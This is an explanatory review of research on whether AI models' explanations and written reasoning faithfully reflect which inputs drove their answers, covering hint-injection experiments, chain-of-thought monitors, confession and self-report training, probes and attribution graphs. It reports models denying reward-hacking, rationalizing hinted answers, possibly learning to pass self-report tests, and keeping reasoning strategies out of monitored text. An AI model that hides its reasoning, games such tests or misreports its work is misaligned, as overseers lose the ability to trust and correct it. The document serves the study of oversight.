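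Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model showed a gain, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy improved by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

Any sensible explanation might provide some of this benefit, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other four families. This consistent drop suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models' explanations lack. But the replacement explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of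 the predictive value seems to come from reasons that any capable model could give for the same answer.

About 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

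### How both results can hold

Mayne and colleagues measure how much explanations improve a second model's accuracy, while Javadov and colleagues count mismatches. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanations have helped a lot, but the second model still gets one case in five wrong. Even with an average gain like this, many statements about individual answers could be false.

The models also had to explain different things. The model in the heart disease test had seen every feature it needed to discuss, but the model in the film test had to predict the effect of a poster it had never seen. If the model with the lighthouse plot says it chose "Drama" because the sisters are grieving, that could be a faithful account of how it read the plot, and it would help someone predict its answer to a similar plot without the grief. The model could still be wrong when it says the poster wouldn't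 change its answer.

Yes-or-no answers are also more stable than lists drawn from 23 genres. The two studies shared no models or tasks, so their results can't show how much each difference contributes.

An assistant's explanation may therefore help the doctor predict how it will handle similar cases, but it is much weaker evidence that the X-ray affected this patient's diagnosis. The doctor can check whether it did by running the assistant again without the X-ray.

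### Whether written reasoning reveals reliance on text

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering describes its evidence without being asked. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reader can tell from this reasoning that a model followed misleading text instead of an image.

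The experiment used geometry problems in which the picture contains the whole question, and added a text hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." It included only problems that the model usually solved without the hint. If the model chose that wrong option more often with the hint than without it, the text had influenced its answer. Most kinds of hint had this effect, and a professor's opinion had more influence than the user's.

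Another model, acting as a monitor, then read the reasoning. In one version of the test, the monitor was given the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, the monitor was not told about the hint and judged only whether the answer was based on the image. The second version is closer to ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which text might mislead a model.

The results depended on how developers had trained the model that wrote the reasoning. The two models trained to reason at length tended to mention the hint, so a monitor that had been told about it often detected its influence. But their long discussions of the diagram made it hard for a monitor that hadn't been told to notice that the answer didn't come from the image. The pattern was reversed for two ordinary models with shorter reasoning, which seldom mentioned the hint but contradicted themselves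 in ways that revealed its influence.

One of the ordinary models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, calculated an angle of 55°, found that this was not an option, and chose the hinted 90° without explanation. The monitor looking for the hint didn't detect it, but the one judging the use of the image detected that the answer didn't follow from the calculation.

Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a reasoning model, correctly calculated a length of 2√3 from the diagram, but then wrote that the professor had said 6 and answered 6. The monitor that had access to the hint detected this, but the monitor assessing image use classified the answer as based on the diagram.

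In that case, the reasoning stated the real basis for the answer, but the monitor misread it, even though its instructions covered how to classify a model that abandons what it saw in the image. A better monitor might recover more from the same text. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 mini on part of the test and found similar scores, but didn't try a leading model.

They also found that models often settle on an answer early. In two ordinary 8-billion-parameter models, at least half of the correct final answers were already the preferred choice before the model wrote any reasoning. Reasoning still changed many answers. On the picture-only problems, it led one of these models to correct 146 of its 283 wrong first answers, but also to replace 47 of its 153 right ones with wrong ones.

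### Training models to give honest reports

Ordinary training can discourage honest reports. If a grader gives one score to an answer and the report attached to it, a model that took a shortcut may score higher by hiding the shortcut. OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions" scores the two separately. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a confession after its main answer, and the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task.

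Suppose, for example, that a coding model earns 1 point for passing its tests and a separate point for an accurate confession. If it cheats to pass the tests, it earns 2 points for admitting this and 1 for denying it. Under a single score that fails any work with an admitted shortcut, it would earn 0 for admitting the cheating and 1 for denying it. Separate rewards therefore remove the incentive to lie about cheating, though the incentive to cheat remains.

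Dietz and colleagues report that the confessions had a low false negative rate, meaning that models that had misbehaved seldom failed to admit it. This result doesn't show that an assistant could report which input it used. An assistant that based its diagnosis on the note instead of the X-ray may have broken no rule, so it would have no misbehavior to confess.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors and found that it then also admitted to hidden objectives. Those objectives were written in its instructions, so it only had to disclose something it could read. A prompt doesn't contain a record of which inputs decided the answer, so a model can't report them just by reading it.

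Dietz and colleagues propose a different design that also prevents reports from changing answers. They train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that stays off while the model answers and turns on only to review the finished answer. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a scoring system and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, the model never admitted exploiting a flaw. With it, the reviews detected 96.6% of the answers that exploited a flaw and cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama model that read the same answers detected only 46.1%, so the adapter seems to draw on information inside the model. Its training covered 11 topics, including flattery and made-up statistics, but it did not cover identifying which input an answer came from.

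### Training reports against what the model does

The training method closest to the use of evidence is the one Hase and Potts (2026) describe in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. It uses the same principle as the film test, comparing what a model writes with how it answers when its input changes:

1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion, and run the model with and without it.
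2. A second model reads the reasoning written with the cue and predicts what the first model answers without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the second model predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful version more likely and the misleading one less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last donut and adds, "I think the answer is no." Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion but presented "no" as its own moral judgment, without disclosing that the opinion had decided the answer. After training, it wrote that most people would judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to the user's view and answer no. The method trains the model to disclose its reliance on the user's opinion, but doesn't train it to stop relying on that opinion.

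On a set of logic questions, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, raised the share of cue-driven answers that a monitor could detect from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Simply telling models to explain themselves faithfully worked much less well. The training usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points.

Training hardly helped with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. On a measure that combines detection and false alarms, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A clinical note that rules out pneumonia resembles a cue against an option. Training on cues also didn't carry over to more general changes to a question, and separate training on those changes improved predictions by only about 2 points. Hase and Potts worked only with text. Their method could in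 principle use a missing X-ray in place of a missing cue, but this would have to be tested separately.

Training a behavior into a model doesn't ensure that the model can describe it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training models to follow constraints, such as avoiding certain ingredients, raised compliance from 4% to 90%. When asked to list the constraints, the trained models scored 0.16 on a five-point scale, down from 0.48 before training.

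Methods that train a model to describe its hidden behavior can produce false descriptions. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) developed an adapter that detected all seven behaviors they had planted. An earlier adapter missed some of them and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. The new adapter still reported behaviors the model did not have, but about half as often.

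Training a model to predict its own behavior can also change that behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports this for a measure of acquiescence, the tendency to agree. The trained models predicted themselves far better than the originals did, but their behavior had also shifted, so accuracy against the training labels overstated their self-knowledge. If a developer trains an assistant to report whether it used the X-ray, the training labels come from ablations run on the model before that training. The developer has to repeat the ablations on the trained model before judging whether its reports are true.

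## Why these explanations are hard to verify

A developer can repeat the ablations on a trained assistant to find out whether its reports match its behavior. A match is useful, but it doesn't prove that a report describes how the assistant reached its answer, and a mismatch doesn't always prove the report wrong.

### Matching behavior doesn't prove a matching cause

Suppose an assistant says it diagnosed pneumonia because of a white patch on an X-ray, and it changes the diagnosis when someone edits the patch out. The explanation matches the behavior. But a model trained on radiologists' reports may mention a white patch whenever it diagnoses pneumonia, so it might have given the same explanation if it had taken the diagnosis from the clinical note.

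*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that most faithfulness tests measure only self-consistency, which is agreement between a model's outputs. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The parts of a network that produce the answer may not share parameters with the parts that produce the explanation.

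A model could be consistent just by imitating people well. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives an example in which Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a biology degree. The researchers asked for a small edit to the résumé that would change the decision, and the model replaced the degree with one in computer science. In a new session, it accepted the edited résumé, so the explanation passed the consistency test. Madsen and colleagues note that a model could pass by predicting a human recruiter's behavior well enough both times, without modeling itself. They would still call the explanation faithful, but Parcalabescu and Frank would not.

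Failed tests can be more revealing. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model judged the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" plausible, explaining that throw-ins are common in soccer. When the two answer options were swapped, it judged the sentence implausible, explaining that goalkeepers and defenders usually take throws. It chose option B both times, and neither explanation mentioned the order of the options. This failure discredits these two explanations, though the model might still explain itself faithfully with a different prompt.

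Different tests also give very different results for the same model. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of LLaMA 2-7B's explanations rated faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 100% on two tests and 0% on three others, all because it hardly responds to edits. A model passes one test if it ignores an added misleading suggestion, but fails another if it ignores mistakes planted in its reasoning.

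Their own measure, CC-SHAP, computes each input's Shapley value for the answer and for the explanation, and takes the cosine similarity of the two sets. Suppose the note, X-ray and blood test contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to a diagnosis, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to its explanation. The score is:

(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.17 / 0.66 ≈ 0.26

CC-SHAP gives a score of 1 when an answer and its explanation draw on the parts of the input in identical proportions. On the sentence questions, explanations written after the answer had average scores between −0.11 and 0.18, so they drew on the input quite differently from the answers. This could be a sign of unfaithfulness, but an honest explanation may also need different details, such as the patch's exact location. Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a step toward measuring faithfulness and say that it, too, measures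 only consistency.

For some purposes, it is enough for a model's reports to be consistent with its behavior. A hospital that wants to know what its assistant will do when an upload fails needs reports that predict that behavior, regardless of how the model produces them. It needs evidence from inside the model only if it wants to claim that the reports describe the model's computation.

### Evidence can enter the reasoning without changing the answer

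OpenAI ran into this problem when it tested whether a monitor could detect a hint's influence by reading GPT-5.4's reasoning. A second program checked the final answers for the same influence. In the part of the test that used the model's memory, the monitor seemed to raise many more false alarms than it had with GPT-5.

When OpenAI's staff read these cases, they found that the reasoning often mentioned the hint and appeared to use it. The monitor's alarms counted as false only because the grader detected no bias in the answers. The effects on the answers were often subtle, so the grader may have missed some. OpenAI also couldn't rule out that the reasoning overstated the model's use of the hint. The company dropped the test from future system cards until it can grade the answers better.

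In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) retells a puzzle about causation with the same structure, from the philosopher Ned Hall. A hiker sees a boulder rolling toward them and survives by ducking. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, a wrong note might lead an assistant to examine an X-ray again and confirm the diagnosis it would have given anyway. Its reasoning would truthfully mention the note, but removing the note would not change the diagnosis. Mueller expects such chains to be common inside neural networks, where each component is influenced by many others.

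A report can state separately whether an input played a part in the reasoning and whether it changed the answer. Comparing probabilities can also show that an input had an effect even when the diagnosis stayed the same.

### When either input would have been enough

If the note and the X-ray are each enough for the system to answer "pneumonia", removing only one doesn't change the answer, so the test misses both causes. Mueller points out that researchers who switch off components inside a network miss duplicate causes in the same way.

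Philosophers distinguish two cases here. In *preemption*, one cause produces the effect, and a backup would have produced it otherwise. If the assistant took its diagnosis from the note and would have used the X-ray only if there were no note, then the note is the input it used, but removing the note can't reveal this. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the standard usage of *overdetermination*, where causes contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. If two people push a car that either could have moved alone, it makes little sense to ask which of them moved it.

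Language models sometimes follow two routes to an answer at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One route went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and a shortcut operated alongside it. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", so the two-step route affected the answer. If the model had said that it first worked out the state, its explanation would have been true but would have left out the shortcut.

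It is better to ask which combinations of inputs are enough for the answer. For example, an assistant could report that the note and the X-ray each support pneumonia and that it would give the same diagnosis from either alone. A tester can check this by running the assistant with each input alone. The tester can also make the inputs contradict each other and see which one the assistant follows, but the assistant may combine them differently when they agree.

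### Removing an input can create an unusual prompt

Vision-language models are rarely trained on questions with missing images. If an assistant's diagnosis changes when the X-ray is removed, the assistant may have lost useful evidence, or it may be reacting to an unusual prompt. It may even switch to a method it never uses when the X-ray is present. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that unnatural text can cause a model to refuse to answer.

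*Why2Speak* (2026) tests whether models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation depend on their written reasoning to make that decision. Disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change decisions, so counting changed decisions greatly overstated how much the content mattered. To correct for this, the researchers compared partial reasoning with neutral filler text, and the remaining effect was modest but statistically reliable.

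Suppose deleting a model's reasoning changes 30% of its decisions and replacing it with filler changes 22%. Only the 8-percentage-point difference is evidence that the content of the reasoning mattered. Lotfinia and colleagues made a similar comparison for images by swapping in other patients' X-rays with the same or the opposite finding.

Testers can also hide an input in a way that looks less strange to the model. Madsen and colleagues replaced important words with "[REDACTED]" instead of deleting them, told the model that the text might contain such markers, and allowed it to answer "unknown". These instructions hardly affected Llama 2's accuracy on complete texts. A model that has never seen a redacted document could still respond oddly to one, so a result is more convincing if it holds for several ways of hiding the same input.

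### Answers vary from run to run

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on 100 examples with seven models. The results of existing tests varied widely because the models generated different explanations each time. The researchers' own measure, CC-SHAP, varied very little because the inputs' contributions stayed almost the same.

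Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. They draw on Jacovi and Goldberg's work for three assumptions behind the tests and argue that language models violate all three.

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | One model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt |
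| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | Removing a comma can change the answer |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent | A model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training |

The objections are sound, but they are reasons to improve the tests rather than abandon them. Testers can measure random variation by repeating runs. Suppose an assistant answers "pneumonia" in 14 of 20 runs with the X-ray and 13 of 20 without it. The difference is 5 percentage points with a standard error of about 15, so there is no sign of an effect. If only 3 of the 20 runs without the X-ray give "pneumonia", the difference is 55 points with a standard error of about 13, and chance is a poor explanation. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. A tester would need about 350 runs with the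 X-ray and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

Testers can use harmless changes, such as an extra comma, as a baseline for sensitivity to wording. If these changes alter the answer as often as removing the X-ray does, the test gives no evidence about whether the system used the X-ray. Madsen and colleagues tried six prompt patterns and treated failure on even one as a serious problem, because ordinary users don't check an explanation by rewording their question. Asking for a report can also change the answer.

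The third objection's own example partly undermines it. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention models that still classify the sentiment of a text after all the emotional words are removed. If a model's explanation had cited those words, the test would have correctly cast doubt on the explanation, as the paper concedes. Redundancy remains a problem, but testing combinations of inputs can reveal it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also want to judge explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. For instance, a model could present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This is a sensible use of explanations because the doctor can check the evidence without knowing how the model works. But it can't replace faithfulness tests when the doctor needs to know whether the model read the X-ray. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves write that "an unfaithful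 explanation cannot be safely acted upon."

### A model can learn to pass the test

Suppose a developer blanks out X-rays and rewards an assistant for correctly reporting whether the image affected its diagnosis. If blanking the image changes 70 of 100 diagnoses, the assistant can be right 70% of the time by always saying the X-ray mattered. It might learn to recognize the test and give accurate reports only during testing. Or it might change its diagnoses to fit its reports, which would make the reports accurate but could make the diagnoses worse.

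Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that artificial test inputs may contain patterns that let a model do well without revealing its reasoning. Rewarding or penalizing a model's written reasoning during training has a similar risk. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), recent work shows that models trained this way can keep using a reasoning strategy while leaving it out of their text.

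Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some kinds of test out of training. They could train the assistant with blank X-rays, then test it with X-rays from other patients and with notes that contradict the image. Hase and Potts used this approach and found that their training on added cues didn't carry over to more general changes. The score should also penalize false claims of reliance, so that the assistant can't score well by saying "everything mattered". An assistant that does well on unfamiliar tests is less likely to have learned a trick, but no finite set of tests can rule it out.

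### What evidence from inside the model can establish

Researchers can look for the cause of an answer in the model's internal computation. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, compared this approach with reading the model's written reasoning. They gave three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag marking one option as correct. If the hint points to option B, the two answers determine the label:

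| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| A | A | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

A reader can spot a resistant answer immediately because it contradicts the hint. Distinguishing motivated answers from aligned ones is harder, since the model picks B in both cases. The researchers trained probes on the models' activations to tell the two apart, and compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

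A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better, though only slightly for Llama. In a harder test that included resistant cases, the early probes ranked a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen other case 65% to 82% of the time. The model's internal state evidently contained signs of the hint's influence before the model began to justify its answer.

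The researchers kept only cases whose reasoning did not explicitly mention the hint, which favored the probes in the comparison. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, and a stronger one might do better with the same text.

Another of their experiments shows why finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model used it. At the end of the reasoning, probes could identify the hinted option more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had rejected the hint. For Qwen on one benchmark, probe accuracy started at 99%, fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end of the reasoning. This suggests that the model returned to the hint before answering, but it doesn't show what effect, if any, the hint had on the answer.

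A deeper weakness is that the labels, like those for the mirage probes, come from comparing answers with and without an input. An "aligned" model would have chosen B without the hint, but it may still have copied B from the hint when it was given one. That answer is still labeled as independent reasoning, so a probe trained on these labels learns to make the same mistake. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge they don't know whether the features their probes use help to cause the answers, or whether the results hold beyond multiple-choice questions with planted hints.

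*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how a model's internal states and visible text develop during reasoning. On TruthfulQA, the two developed more similarly when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end. The detector learns from pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so it too depends on correct labels.

Changing a model's internal state gives stronger evidence than reading it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran two small Pythia models on math problems with and without written reasoning. They took a few internal features from the runs with reasoning and inserted them into the runs without it. This made the correct answer significantly more likely in the model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million. So in the larger model, some of what happens during written reasoning helps produce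 the answer, but this doesn't establish that any particular sentence of the reasoning is true.

Lindsey and colleagues come closest to checking individual explanations. Their method has three steps:

1. They build a more readable substitute for parts of the model, using 30 million features that often stand for recognizable concepts, such as "Texas".
2. They draw a graph of how the active features affect each other and the answer. It is only a hypothesis, because the substitute reproduces the original model imperfectly.
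3. They suppress or replace features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of this research, reports a comparison of such graphs with Claude's written reasoning on math problems. The two matched on one problem. On a harder one, the researchers asked Claude to check a proposed solution that was wrong. Claude's written reasoning defended the solution, but the graph indicated that Claude had worked backward from it. When given the same problem without a proposed solution, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph indicated that it had guessed.

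Such a trace can contradict a specific statement, which a citation or a plausible explanation can't do, but it can't yet serve as a routine check. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases reveal only a small part of what the model did. The substitute also leaves unexplained the attention layers, which move information from the note or X-ray to the answer. Anyone without access to the model's internals, including most hospitals that use a commercial model, can't run the test.

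### Visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

Written reasoning is easier to inspect than activations, and monitors still benefit from it. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Overall, GPT-5.4's reasoning was somewhat less useful to monitors than GPT-5's but slightly more useful than GPT-5.2's. The model was also poor at controlling its reasoning on request. It followed instructions such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters in 0.3% of reasoning texts that were 10,000 characters long.

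OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to solve problems without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can follow a model, but the researchers conclude that more capable models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Some experimental designs carry out intermediate steps entirely in lists of numbers instead of text.

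The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The finding is about catching undesirable behavior in general, not identifying which input a model used. But if a model can reach a diagnosis without writing down the steps, its text may not show whether it read the X-ray. A hospital that has checked one model's written reasoning against ablations would therefore need to repeat the check when it switches to a newer model.
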